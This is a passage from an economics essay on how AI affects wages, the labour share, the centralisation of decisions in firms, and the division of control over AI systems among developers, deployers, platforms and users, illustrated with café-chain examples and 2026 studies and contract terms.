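Korinek and Suh also consider jobs that society reserves for people even when machines could do them, such as those of priests and judges. Enough of these "nostalgic" jobs could keep labour scarce and wages growing. Where customers prefer a person, reserving the job loses no value, because the AI's version is worth less to them. A legal ban can raise or lower value, as the machine example shows. At R = 30, banning the AI raises the net value from 30 to 37.5 because it prevents wasteful displacement, though the owner's gain drops from 30 to 25. At R = 60, the same ban preserves the worker's 12.5 but lowers total value by 22.5. Letting the AI work and paying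 her the 12.5 would avoid that loss. Nottingham is wary of such bans and adds that high human wages are a reason to automate, so the better a protected job pays, the more others gain by finding a way around the protection.

### Rising wages with a falling labour share

Workers could also do well even if machine owners received a growing share of income. The labour share is the part of national income paid for work, and the average hourly wage equals the labour share times output per hour. If output per hour is 100 and the labour share is 60%, the wage is 60. If automation raises output per hour to 130 and lowers the labour share to 50%, the wage rises to 65.

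Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, prove that in a competitive economy the labour share that gives the highest wage depends only on the amount of capital per worker. Where the actual share is above that level, automation that lowers it will raise wages. They estimate that the share was above that level on average in all twelve industrialised countries they examined, and that its fall contributed about 16% of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019. The estimate for the United States uses 66 years of data. The result for the other eleven countries is much less certain because it pools at most 27 years of data from each.

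Two features of the theorem limit how far it applies to AI that replaces workers altogether. The first is that a labour share of zero always means a wage of zero, however large output becomes. The share that maximises wages is above zero, and an economy can fall past it. The second is that the theorem assumes competition. Autor and Kausik acknowledge that if the labour share falls because owners use market power or extract a larger cut, wages should fall with it. This happens in the machine example with R = 20, where output stays at 50 while the worker's pay drops from 25 to 15. The effect on wages therefore depends heavily on whether AI lowers the labour share by making production more efficient or by giving employers a better alternative in bargaining, and we cannot tell which from the share alone.

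### Evidence from national accounts and payrolls

Employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). This puts 2026 on course to be the first year with a share below half since records began in 1929. A smaller share doesn't mean that pay fell. Real gross domestic income grew at an annual rate of 4.4% that quarter, and profits rose by $206 billion, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026).

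AI cannot have caused most of the decline, because most of it happened too early. Phillips (2026), in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* for Axios, reports a different measure, which covers businesses outside farming. On that measure, the labour share was 66.2% at the end of 1960 and has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010. It was 53.7% in the first quarter of 2026, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* reports a further fall to 52.8% in the second. Economists' explanations for the long decline include earlier technology, globalisation, weaker unions and the growth of dominant firms. AI may have added to the last few points of decline, but we cannot tell from these totals by how much.

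Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used data from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. They followed a fixed set of firms with 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers from January 2021 to June 2026, and sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks AI could affect. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the three least exposed. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with their employment in the less exposed ones. Older workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment at these firms rose by about 6%.

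The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people, not because more of them left or lost their jobs. The machine example can produce the same pattern. If the AI has R = 30, a worker who has already trained to level 5 stays, because the pair still produce 50 and her training is a cost she has already paid. Someone who has yet to train would lose by starting. The same AI can therefore keep newcomers out of an occupation while its experienced workers stay. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest another reason, that AI replaces textbook knowledge more easily than knowledge gained from experience. In line with this, young people's employment fell most in occupations where people mainly used AI to take over tasks, and not in those where they mainly used it for assistance.

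The findings on pay fit the example less well. An AI with R = 30 would cut the trained worker's pay from 25 to 10, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base pay between more and less exposed jobs. Among people who stayed with the same employer, real base pay grew slightly more slowly in exposed occupations. Employers rarely cut wages outright, so any effect may take years to appear. The data also omit bonuses and shares, which make up a large part of pay in many of the most exposed jobs.

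Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. When they compare occupations with similar shares of graduates, the difference between the most and least exposed groups shrinks from 18 to 9 percentage points. The part that disappears could be due to something else that hurt educated young people, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, or to AI itself, since AI is good at what schools teach. Exposed occupations had also boomed in 2020 and then lost ground before ChatGPT existed, although by late 2022 they were back at their earlier position and they have kept falling since. A more serious concern is that in a large government survey, the gap between 2022 and 2024 was about 2 percentage points, too small to distinguish from zero, compared with 13 in the payroll data.

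Research from Canada is less alarming. *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026), by Tahsin Mehdi and Marc Frenette for Statistics Canada, found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025 whether or not an occupation was exposed to AI. They add that some of the trends began before AI tools were widely available, and that the pandemic's aftermath, population changes and trade tensions with the United States could explain others. But the Bank of Canada found that unemployed people have had growing difficulty getting jobs in highly exposed occupations, while workers have continued to lose or leave those jobs at close to the same rate as in other occupations. This resembles the American pattern, except that the Bank dates the increase in risk from 2019, too early for generative AI to explain all of it.

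French evidence is also mixed. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) concluded that nobody can yet determine the total effect on employment, because too little time has passed and firms' use of AI remains modest. It did see signs of slower employment growth among young workers, and warned that some firms blame AI for redundancies they would have made anyway. Genre and Parpais report on a Banque de France survey of some 7,000 firms in early 2026. Managers expected AI to have a moderately negative effect on employment over the next three years, though they may be wrong about their own plans.

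These studies all measure jobs or pay, not how hard workers are to replace. The study of unexpected deaths in small German firms did measure this, but its data ended in 2011. If AI is weakening workers' bargaining position, a repeat of that study with recent data should find smaller raises for the colleagues of a worker who dies, especially in occupations where AI can take over that worker's tasks.

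## How AI moves decisions from local staff to headquarters

AI may shift decisions from a worker to head office even when she keeps her job. A café manager who knows what her neighbourhood likes to eat is the natural person to choose the menu. If head office can learn the same thing from an AI system that analyses every receipt, it can choose the menu itself.

In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) use the property-rights model to work out when such a shift makes economic sense. Their title alludes to a 1945 essay by the economist Friedrich Hayek, who was arguing against Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner. Lange and Lerner thought that a planning board with enough information could set prices and production targets for a whole economy. Hayek answered that no board could have that information, because much of it is local, changes quickly and is hard to put into words,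 so decisions had to stay with the people on the spot. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig ask whether this still holds, for firms as well as economies, once AI can gather and use what those people know.

### Two cafés and a headquarters

The model has two café managers and a headquarters. Each manager puts effort into her own café, for instance by learning the local cuisine, and headquarters makes its own investments. Contracts cannot specify the effort or the investments. Either each manager owns her café or headquarters owns both. The three later divide their earnings by the Shapley value, which gives each party the average of what it adds across every order in which the three could join the deal. Headquarters can make a deal with just one manager, but the two managers cannot make a deal without headquarters.

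The result depends on two numbers. The coordination multiplier, λ, is how many times more a manager's extra effort is worth when headquarters directs both cafés together. If shared purchasing and a common menu double the value of that effort, λ is 2. The local autonomy parameter, α, is the fraction of the effort's value that the manager could still get if she ran her café without headquarters.

Suppose that an extra hour of her effort adds $60 to what she and headquarters can earn from her café, and that α is 0.4, so the hour would add $24 if she worked alone. The three could join in six orders. In three of them she comes before headquarters and, if she owns her café, adds $24, which contributes $12 to her average. In one order headquarters comes first and she comes second, adding $60, which contributes another $10. In the other two she comes last, and what she adds doesn't depend on who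 owns the cafés.

If headquarters owns both cafés, she has nothing to work with until headquarters joins, so she loses the $12. But headquarters now brings both cafés to a deal with her, so the $10 becomes $10λ. Her incentive is stronger under headquarters ownership if 10λ is more than 22, or λ is above 2.2. For any value of α, the threshold for λ is 1 + 3α.

Headquarters always has a stronger incentive to invest when it owns the cafés. If λ exceeds 1 + 3α, headquarters ownership also strengthens the managers' incentives, so it creates more value. Headquarters ownership can still be better when λ is below that threshold. If λ is only 2, for example, the managers put in less effort under headquarters ownership but headquarters invests more, so total value could rise or fall. It might rise in a chain that depends mainly on its national brand.

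In the model, headquarters and the two managers always bargain their way to the best plan, so they coordinate the cafés whoever owns them. The multiplier still matters because it changes what headquarters and one manager could earn if the other manager stayed out, and so how much of her effort's value each manager keeps. In practice, independent owners often fail to agree. This is the usual argument for central control, and it makes the case for headquarters stronger than it is in the formula. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig note that ten units dealing directly with each other need 90 links between them, while a headquarters in the middle needs only ten.

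### Know-how that can change hands

The result is different if only the manager knows how to run her café and nobody can take that knowledge from her. Even if headquarters owns both buildings, it cannot use the second café without the second manager, so it has no coordination gain to offer the first manager. Owning the cafés then gives headquarters no extra incentive to invest and weakens the managers' incentives. Each manager should therefore own her café, whatever the value of λ. This is Hayek's argument in terms of property rights. Assets that are useless apart should have one owner, and since the knowledge cannot be transferred, the café should belong to the manager who has it.

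AI could make the knowledge alienable, so that headquarters can own it together with the café. Central ownership then becomes possible, but whether it is the better choice again depends on whether λ exceeds 1 + 3α. Hitzig and Brynjolfsson (2025) made the same point in a simpler workshop version of their paper, under the same title, with one entrepreneur and one headquarters. In that version, the entrepreneur should own the physical asset too as long as the knowledge stays with her. Once the knowledge can be transferred, the better owner depends on whose investment matters more.

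Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe several ways AI makes local knowledge transferable. It can read archives and business records that were too scattered to use. It can learn skills that people never wrote down, from transcripts of their conversations or recordings of where experts look. It can also find patterns that no one knew about, for example in fraudulent payments. A shopkeeper might once have known better than any distant executive which customer always wanted peppermint ice cream, but staff at Walmart's headquarters in Arkansas can now find such preferences in its sales data.

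Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs (2025) explain in *Transformative AI and Firms* that older machines could take over a task only if someone could state its rules. In 1985, for example, engineers at the Japanese company Matsushita were trying to build a home bread-making machine, but the dough baked unevenly. They compared X-rays of dough kneaded by the machine and by a baker, and learned nothing they could use. A modern AI system can learn a skill from examples even if neither the expert nor the developer can explain it. The paper calls this codifying knowledge, although nobody has to write the knowledge down. The skill is stored in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so anyone who copies the weights gets the skill. A headquarters could therefore own a manager's know-how without understanding it.

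### How many cafés one office can handle

Hayek also objected that even if all local knowledge could reach the centre, somebody there would have to take it in, and one mind can handle only so much. Large firms have traditionally dealt with this by leaving routine decisions to people lower down and sending only the difficult ones up. Alfred Sloan, the head of General Motors, said in 1924 that he worked fairly hard, "but on exceptions" (quoted by Chatterji and colleagues).

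Brynjolfsson and Hitzig add this limit to the model. A chain now has N cafés with similar managers, and headquarters can process only K of them at a time. Central ownership deprives every manager of the chance to run her café alone, but only the K cafés that headquarters can process gain from coordination. Central ownership is certain to be more efficient if λ exceeds

(N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

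With two cafés and no limit on processing, this reduces to 1 + 3α. Like the simpler test, it is sufficient but not necessary. The table shows the threshold for a chain of ten cafés.

| Cafés headquarters can process (K) | α = 0 | α = 0.4 | α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.00 | 7.44 | 9.89 |
| 5 | 2.00 | 2.98 | 3.96 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.49 | 1.98 |

If α is 0.4 and headquarters can process five of the ten cafés, joint direction must nearly triple the value of a manager's effort before central ownership is certain to be better in the model. If AI lets headquarters process all ten, a gain of about 50% is enough. The case for central ownership is stronger because headquarters can process more cafés, even if the managers are as skilled as before and their cafés are worth just as much on their own.

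Several developments are raising K. According to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, by 2025 AI models could take in several hundred to a couple of thousand pages at once and search large databases for relevant facts, and engineers had made each answer faster and cheaper. But K may stop rising if people still have to check the important decisions. *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital* (2026) predicts that as AI takes over routine work, each supervisor will at first be able to oversee more subordinates, but that the number will level off if each subordinate still needs a fixed amount of the supervisor's time.

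The formula also treats coordination as equally valuable whether headquarters combines two cafés or all ten. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that this is a strong assumption. A chain may get most of its savings from combining the first few cafés, in which case a further rise in K would matter less than the table suggests.

### What earlier technology did

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite evidence from the 1980s, when the American chain Mrs. Fields Cookies installed a system at headquarters that forecast customer traffic for each shop. It gave staff instructions on when to mix dough, which cookies to bake, whether to call in extra help and when to hand out free samples. Debbi Fields, a founder of the company, said a manager's job was now to carry out the plan, "not to plan".

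Walmart did something similar on a much larger scale. From 1987 it connected every store to headquarters by satellite, so staff there could follow each product's sales as they happened. By 1991 a computer system was generating each store's orders automatically. Managers at headquarters, each responsible for a category of goods, decided what every store would stock and negotiated with the manufacturers.

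Decisions moved to the centre in these cases, but Walmart's store managers had never owned their stores. Headquarters already held the residual control rights and began leaving fewer decisions to local staff. The model is about who owns the assets, so evidence about firm size is more relevant to it. American retailers with fewer than 100 employees took more than half of retail spending in 1982 but about a quarter by 2017, according to the Institute for Local Self-Reliance, an advocacy group for local business. The four largest firms' share of retail sales rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. Across the private sector, the share of the four largest firms in an industry has risen by 5 to 8 percentage points since the late 1990s.

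Other work that Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite finds that firms that invest heavily in information technology tend to grow larger, and that large spending on software predicts a later rise in market share. But most of the growth in retail concentration happened before companies had AI that could learn a manager's know-how. Concentration also has other possible causes, such as mergers, and it does not show who makes decisions inside a large firm. The historical evidence makes the theory plausible, but it cannot show how strong the effect of AI will be.

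Software that forecasts from data is closer to AI. *Predictive Analytics and Organizational Architecture* examined its use with US Census Bureau data on more than 25,000 factories in 2010 and 2015. Many more of the factories began using it during that period. Headquarters typically decided what data to collect, and where it did, local managers had less say in other decisions. More employees also knew their plant's numerical targets. This fits Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's prediction, though firms that were already centralising may have been more likely to buy the software.

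### Recent studies point both ways

Switzerland provides a counterexample. Lehmann (2026), in *HR analytics*, found that Swiss organisations that analyse staff data to guide personnel decisions left more decisions to people lower down, both in daily operations and in strategy, after adjusting for other differences between organisations. He suggests that the analysis could give local managers new information. It could also make their work easier to check, which would reduce the risk to headquarters of letting them decide.

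On-board computers also made work easier to check, yet Baker and Hubbard found that trucking firms responded by taking over ownership of trucks from drivers. The two results are compatible. Better monitoring may centralise ownership while decentralising everyday decisions, because a firm that can see how well an employee uses its assets has less need to make her an owner and can safely give her more freedom. This freedom is less secure than ownership because headquarters can withdraw it.

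The theoretical paper *Artificial Intelligence and Job Design* (October 2026) predicts that, as AI systems improve and firms collect more data, decisions will become more centralised and most jobs will involve less discretion, except for those of the people who manage the AI. The Swiss study suggests that this shift is at least not automatic, although software for analysing personnel data is much weaker than the AI the theory describes.

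*AI-Native Firms* (Kim and Koning, 2026) compares start-ups built around AI with others founded at about the same time in the same industry. The AI start-ups had about 25% fewer employees but similar valuations. Managers' share of the workforce was roughly 15% lower, and there were fewer levels of management. The main sample was nearly 2,900 companies from Y Combinator, an American programme for start-ups. HCAMag's *Will AI-native firms require fewer workers?* reports that the gap in headcount was only 12% in a broader sample of companies with venture capital.

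Fewer managers could mean that the founders decide everything, or that employees decide more without asking anyone. Hitzig and Brynjolfsson list AI start-ups among the more centralised kinds of organisation, but the example on their slide looks more like local initiative than central control. In it, a founder of the start-up Gamma describes a product manager who needed better data and built a tool to get it himself instead of sending a request to a specialist team.

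### Could AI strengthen the local owner?

The economist Avi Goldfarb argues in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a published comment on Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's paper, that they may have the direction of transfer wrong. In a franchise, where a local business owner pays to use a chain's brand and methods, the manual already spells out many of the local decisions. The unwritten skill is often at headquarters, in marketing and supply management. If AI makes that skill transferable, a restaurant owner could forecast demand and plan her stock as well as a large chain, and might no longer need the chain.

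In the model, this means a higher α. Suppose AI raises α from 0.4 to 0.8 and K from five cafés to all ten. The threshold falls from 2.98 to 1.98, because the gain in processing outweighs the effect of the manager's greater independence. If headquarters could already process all ten, the same rise in α would raise the threshold from 1.49 to 1.98. So AI may favour headquarters where the main problem was handling too much information, and local owners where it was a lack of expertise.

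Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that know-how can also flow outwards, but expect central ownership to keep its advantage where coordination matters greatly. Goldfarb answers the coordination argument by pointing to online marketplaces such as Amazon and Shopify, which provide small sellers with payments, delivery and data analysis while the sellers still decide what to sell. This is a good reply for daily business decisions, but the owner still controls the marketplace, so a seller who depends on it is less independent than one with her own shop.

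His argument also depends on AI being widely available. He notes that 40% of American adults under 65 had used generative AI by late 2024, and that competition between models should limit any one developer's power. But a national chain still has an advantage over a café owner with the same AI model, because the chain can also feed the model data from hundreds of cafés.

The two sides disagree about what would count as centralisation. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has predicted companies worth a billion dollars with only one employee. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention these companies as a sign of growing centralisation, while Goldfarb says they could equally be a radical form of decentralisation. One person decides everything inside such a company, but control across the economy would be more dispersed if there were millions of these companies and more concentrated if there were a dozen.

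### Cheaper contracts and the size of firms

Another argument for smaller firms goes back to the economist Ronald Coase, who asked in 1937 why firms exist when people could buy everything they need on the market. He answered that people who use the market have to find out prices, negotiate, write contracts and check that the other side keeps to them. A firm saves some of these transaction costs by employing people and telling them what to do.

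AI agents, which carry out tasks on a person's behalf, could do much of this work very cheaply. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues expect them to significantly change what firms make themselves and what they buy. An agent can ask hundreds of suppliers for quotes at once and negotiate for months at little cost. A café owner with such an agent might get good terms from bakeries and coffee importers without belonging to a chain.

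The chapter does not predict that firms will shrink, though people often read it that way. *The Coasean Singularity is nigh*, from the financial newsletter Blockworks, goes further and suggests that zero transaction costs could mean companies with no employees, or no reason to set up a firm at all. The chapter also describes new costs. When AI makes applying for jobs almost effortless, employers have to sort through far more applications, and sellers may find new ways to make their prices hard to compare. Shahidi and colleagues recall that many economists expected the internet to make prices for the same product converge, but this largely did not happen.

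Coase compared the cost of using the market with the cost of organising work inside a firm, and AI lowers both. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, argue that human weaknesses usually limit a firm's growth. People communicate slowly, and many need supervision because they would rather not work hard. AI agents can pass on information almost instantly and, if their designers succeed, have no wish to be idle. A firm may also improve its agents with data from their work and copy the improvement to every site, which gives large firms an advantage. Hadfield and Koh cite a model in which falling organisational costs cause a sudden shift from many specialised firms to a few that operate across many industries.

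So the effect on firm size depends on which cost falls faster. *The Headless Firm* (2026) suggests this will differ between industries. A large firm can build a system once and use it everywhere if knowledge changes slowly, as in logistics and much of manufacturing. Where knowledge changes fast, it has to keep rewriting systems that depend on one another, while a small firm can switch to a better supplier. This is a prediction, but it has a precedent in trucking, where one kind of on-board computer favoured companies' own fleets and another favoured hired carriers.

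The property-rights theory complicates Coase's argument. If AI agents could write contracts with fewer gaps, owners would have less left to decide, so it would matter less who they were. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig doubt that AI will close the gaps, because it also creates new situations for contracts to cover. They suggest that local AI systems may therefore need residual control rights to act when something unforeseen happens. A local system may well need permission to act, but that doesn't mean the café needs a local owner. In the theory, people are given ownership to encourage their effort, and an AI system doesn't need a share of the profits to make an effort.

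A simpler reason to make decisions locally is that distance causes delay. A vehicle on Mars has to act on its own because instructions from Earth take minutes to arrive, and trading software gains from being close to the exchange. But most cafés, shops and offices can easily wait a second for an answer.

Law and custom could keep more decisions local. Competition authorities can block mergers, privacy rules can stop a company from pooling its data, and licensing rules may still require a doctor or pilot to make certain decisions. Many people may also prefer a human judge or therapist. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig regard these as real limits, though political choices could remove them. They also expect a period of rapid change to favour local decision-makers, so the first years of AI adoption could look like decentralisation even if they are right that AI centralises decisions in the long run.

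### Evidence that would settle the question

A firm's purchases from other firms, as a share of its sales, would help show whether AI reduces the cost of transactions between firms more than the cost of management within them. If cheaper transactions are the stronger force, that share should rise as firms adopt AI. If cheaper management is stronger, it should fall, and the largest firms should gain market share. The number of employees is a poor test because it can fall in either case. A firm may need fewer people because its headquarters runs everything with AI, or because it now buys the work from others.

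UNC Kenan-Flagler's *Generative AI is changing how startups scale* (2026) reports on research in which venture capitalists backed more companies with smaller sums, and one of the researchers expects "not more jobs, but more firms". More start-ups would support Goldfarb only if they survived as independent businesses. If large firms bought most of the successful ones, the number of start-ups could rise while the economy became more concentrated.

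Researchers would need to record which decisions local managers may make without permission, such as hiring staff, setting prices or choosing suppliers, before and after their firm adopts AI. *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital* proposes measuring how many people each supervisor oversees, how many decisions she makes and how long she spends reviewing each subordinate's work. It warns that firms may give harder work to their better supervisors, which could make AI seem to have an effect it does not have. General scores of how exposed an occupation is to AI would not solve this problem.

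Franchises would be a particularly good test of ownership because many chains own some outlets and license others to local owners. If Brynjolfsson and Hitzig are right, chains that adopt AI should buy back outlets, especially where outlets depend heavily on one another. If Goldfarb is right, more local owners should leave their chains or negotiate lower fees. Researchers could find out which is happening by comparing similar outlets in chains that adopted AI at different times, much as Baker and Hubbard compared similar trucks.

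## How control over an AI system is divided between developer, business, platform and user

A café chain that owns all its outlets but runs them with rented AI depends on other companies' decisions. Suppose it has dismissed its purchasing staff, and an AI agent now orders its coffee from a wholesaler's website. The developer that trained the model controls its weights and can change or withdraw it. A cloud provider owns the computers the model runs on. The chain is the deployer, the business that uses the model to produce something, and it sets the agent's tasks and budget. The wholesaler's website is the platform the agent acts on, and the wholesaler can block automated orders. A café manager who uses the system may be able to correct an order if head office lets her.

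The developer, the cloud provider, the chain and the wholesaler can each stop the coffee from arriving. Most deployers will have to rely on a contract, even though Hart and Moore's rule that assets useless apart should have one owner seems to call for a merger. A merger can work for a coal mine that serves one power plant, but a model can serve a million businesses at once, and they cannot all own it.

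### The decisions two developers reserve

Hart's coal contract was incomplete because it did not mention ash. AI developers' contracts are incomplete in a different way. Developers expect models, prices and rules to change, and their contracts specify who will decide on the changes rather than what the changes will be. The table compares Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* as of November 2026 with the May 2025 version of OpenAI's standard business agreement. The last column covers an agreement that OpenAI offers to US government buyers, approved in April 2026.

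| Decision | Anthropic, standard terms | OpenAI, standard agreement | OpenAI, US government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raising list prices | Takes effect 30 days after posting | Takes effect 14 days after posting | The order fixes the price |
| Reducing the service | No specific protection | Customer has five business days to give notice that it will leave | Needs the government's consent |
| Ending the contract without a breach | Either side at any time, but Anthropic must give 30 days' notice | As a rule, neither side before the agreed term ends | OpenAI must use the government's disputes procedure |
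| Suspending access | Security risk, misuse, legal bar, materially higher costs or loss of a supplier | Legal requirement, breach or security emergency | Legal requirement or security emergency; other cases go to the disputes procedure |
| Changing the terms | Takes effect 30 days after posting | 30 days' notice if the change is material; signed orders keep the old terms | Material changes need both signatures |

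Hart knew of few contracts that assign bargaining power directly, but Anthropic's price clause nearly does so. The company can set a new rate, and a customer without a separate agreement can pay it or leave. The value of the right to leave depends on the customer's alternatives.

A customer that loses access can recover little in damages. Suppose a business paid Anthropic $200,000 over the past year and loses $5 million in sales during an outage. Anthropic's terms exclude lost profits and cap other damages at the $200,000 the business paid. If the business lost access because of a suspension that the terms allow, Anthropic owes nothing. OpenAI's standard agreement has a similar cap, with exceptions for gross negligence and some other failures.

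Both developers give customers ownership of what the model produces for them. Under these terms, neither may train its models on a customer's data, though OpenAI may if the customer agrees. This limit on training protects a deployer from having its know-how copied, as the worker's was in the machine example. Anthropic also forbids customers to use its services to train competing models, and OpenAI has a similar rule with narrow exceptions. These rules stop an employer from training a rival model on the work of the AI that replaced its employees, even though it may be free to train an AI on records of the employees' own work.

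Developers have good reasons to reserve some of these decisions. They could not respond to a new form of attack if thousands of customers had to agree first, and keeping every old model running would be expensive. But the government agreement shows that OpenAI can manage with fewer rights when it has to. The agreement attributes the changes to procurement law, so they do not result only from the government's size as a customer. Large private customers can also negotiate their own terms, while a café chain probably has to accept the standard ones.

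### The cloud provider and the employee

The developer may also depend on a supplier. Anthropic can suspend a customer if one of Anthropic's vendors cuts off something the service needs, and it is not liable for the customer's losses. Customers also have no part in the contracts between developers and cloud companies. Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider in 2023. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026), the two companies later dropped the exclusivity clause, but until April 2026 they did not change a section on the interface that other businesses use to build OpenAI's models into their products.

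A developer can still have a contract with customers who rent its model through a cloud company. Under the terms in Anthropic (2024), for example, customers who used Claude on Vertex, Google's cloud service for AI models, also had a contract with Anthropic.

Employees have the weakest rights. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), a company's administrators may be able to remove a worker's access to ChatGPT and, in the version for large companies, read and delete her content. The same terms make the customer responsible for what an AI agent does on its behalf, including purchases, so the customer has a reason to supervise the agent and limit its powers. But the customer can't retrain the model, so it bears some of the risk of mistakes that only the developer can fix.

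### Control through access

In the property-rights theory, power comes from owning assets that other people need. The developer owns none of the café chain's assets but may still be able to influence how the chain operates. Raghuram Rajan and Luigi Zingales offer one explanation in *Power in a Theory of the Firm* (1998), where they argue that a firm can give people power by letting them work with a critical resource. This access can motivate people better than ownership because it helps only those who learn to use the resource well, while an owner has some power even without effort. Ownership can also discourage people from specialising.

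*The Influence of the Financial Revolution on the Nature of Firms*, by Rajan and Zingales, illustrates this with the advertising agency Saatchi and Saatchi. Institutional investors who disliked the agency's direction tried to cut its chairman Maurice Saatchi's pay. He left, taking key executives and important clients with him. The investors had the legal rights of owners, but those who followed him had built their work around his talent and would have been much less productive without him.

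A deployer can become dependent on a model in the same way. The café chain writes instructions that suit this model, connects it to the tills, learns which of its mistakes to look for and dismisses the people who used to do the work. Each step makes the model more useful to the chain relative to other models, which gives the developer power over the chain even though it owns none of the cafés.

Rajan and Zingales' theory also implies that the café chain, having become unusually good at using the model, could gain power over the developer, but only if the developer needs this particular customer. If the chain leaves, the developer loses a small fee, while the chain may be unable to order coffee.

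The relationship is more balanced when the deployer controls something the developer needs. In January 2026 the software company ServiceNow signed a three-year deal to build OpenAI's models into its products. The deal reportedly included a revenue commitment from ServiceNow, and its value would depend on how many of ServiceNow's customers used the models (SiliconANGLE, *ServiceNow partners with OpenAI to develop and deploy enterprise-grade AI agents*, 2026). Although ServiceNow depends on the models, OpenAI also depends on ServiceNow to reach those customers.

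Rajan and Zingales think Saatchi's directors should have intervened much earlier, for instance by deciding which executives dealt with which clients. A deployer could do the equivalent by keeping its instructions, test cases and customer records in a form that works with any model.

### When switching costs allow hold-up

Suppose the chain pays $300,000 a year for its model, and a rival developer offers an equally good one at the same price. Before the chain builds anything, neither developer can charge more than the other. Once it has built its ordering system around the first model, switching to the second would cost $200,000 for new connections, new tests and a few weeks of mistakes.

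If the chain needs the system for one more year, the developer can raise the price to almost $500,000 before leaving becomes cheaper. If the chain needs it for four years, an increase of more than $50,000 a year would drive it away. In both cases, the developer can extract no more in total than the $200,000 switching cost. If the developer's model is better than the rival's, the developer can also charge for the difference in quality.

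The chain can protect itself by designing the system to work with either model. If this costs $40,000 and reduces the switching cost to $50,000, it removes $150,000 of possible hold-up. But the $40,000 doesn't make the coffee better or cheaper, so it is wasted if the developer never intended to raise the price. The owner of the power plant faced the same choice when he considered building halfway between several mines.

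Hold-up is harder if the developer charges everyone the same price, because an increase aimed at customers who cannot easily leave would also put off new ones, who can still choose a rival. The developer therefore needs a way to treat established customers differently, such as negotiating renewals individually. Retiring an old model also mainly affects established customers, because new ones would probably choose the latest model anyway.

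Developers often retire AI models and tools. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* reports that OpenAI gave customers about three months to stop using one version of the model. OpenAI gave users of Agent Builder, a tool for building AI agents, almost six months, from the announcement on 3 June 2026 to the planned shutdown on 30 November, according to its *Deprecations* page. It suggested two replacements, both its own products.

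These cases show who pays when a developer changes its plans, but they are not evidence of hold-up. OpenAI did not demand a higher price for keeping the old products, and in an email reproduced in *Deprecation notice*, a post on its developer forum, it said another group of retirements was meant to improve reliability and make models easier to choose. Retirements may even weaken a developer's hold on its customers. If moving to the developer's own replacement costs the chain $120,000 and moving to the rival costs $200,000, only the $80,000 difference still ties it to the developer.

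Renting a model also changes the chain's risk of hold-up. Its purchasing staff were expensive to replace, but they seldom all left on the same day unless they went on strike. If the developer suspends the chain's access, every copy of the model stops working for it at once. The chain now faces one large risk instead of many small ones. A hold-up may be less likely, but the chain would be less able to cope with it.

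### Who may send an agent into an account?

The chain's agent also needs to use the wholesaler's website. The chain's staff are allowed to log in to its account there and order coffee, but the account's terms might not settle whether software is allowed to do so for them. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) treats this as a question of residual control. It defines a delegation right as an account holder's right to let an automated agent do things for her that she is already allowed to do herself. The agent acts in her name and gains no powers that she lacks, and she can withdraw its permission at any time.

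The model has a user, an agent provider, and a platform. Each makes investments that no contract can specify, and they later divide the gains according to the Shapley value. Control over the agent's access affects what the user and the agent provider could achieve without the platform's consent.

This example uses illustrative numbers, not Zhang and Xu's. Suppose that automated ordering is worth 60 if the user, the provider and the wholesaler all cooperate. Under platform control, the wholesaler can block the agent, so the user and the provider can achieve nothing without the wholesaler, and each of the three receives 20. Under user control, the wholesaler is not allowed to block the agent, and the user and the provider can achieve 48 without its cooperation. If all three cooperate, the user and the provider then receive 28 each, and the wholesaler receives 4.

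If an improvement to the agent raises both values by a tenth, the provider gains 2 under platform control and 2.8 under user control. Platform control therefore creates an ordinary hold-up problem, discouraging the provider from adapting the agent to the site and the user from working out good instructions and ways to monitor it.

User control instead discourages the provider from investing in safeguards that protect other customers. Suppose the agent sometimes exposes other customers' data, and a safeguard would cost the provider 5 but spare those customers a loss of 10. The provider bears none of that loss, so it has no reason to buy the safeguard.

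Zhang and Xu's third option, certified delegation, protects an agent's access only if the agent meets standards for authorisation, security, data use and record-keeping. If it fails them, it returns to platform control. In the example, the provider receives 28 − 5 = 23 with the safeguard and 20 without it, so it now buys the safeguard. If the safeguard cost more than 8, the provider would not buy it and would have to negotiate with the wholesaler.

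Zhang and Xu use two disputes to explain why the best rule may vary. The first is between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity. An agent that compares products could save shoppers a lot of time, but it might also bypass advertising or make fraud harder to detect. The second is between the messaging service WeChat and the AI assistant Doubao. An agent that reads a user's messages also reads what other people wrote to her. Those people never agreed to that, so the case for letting the platform refuse is stronger. Zhang and Xu do not judge the legal merits of either dispute.

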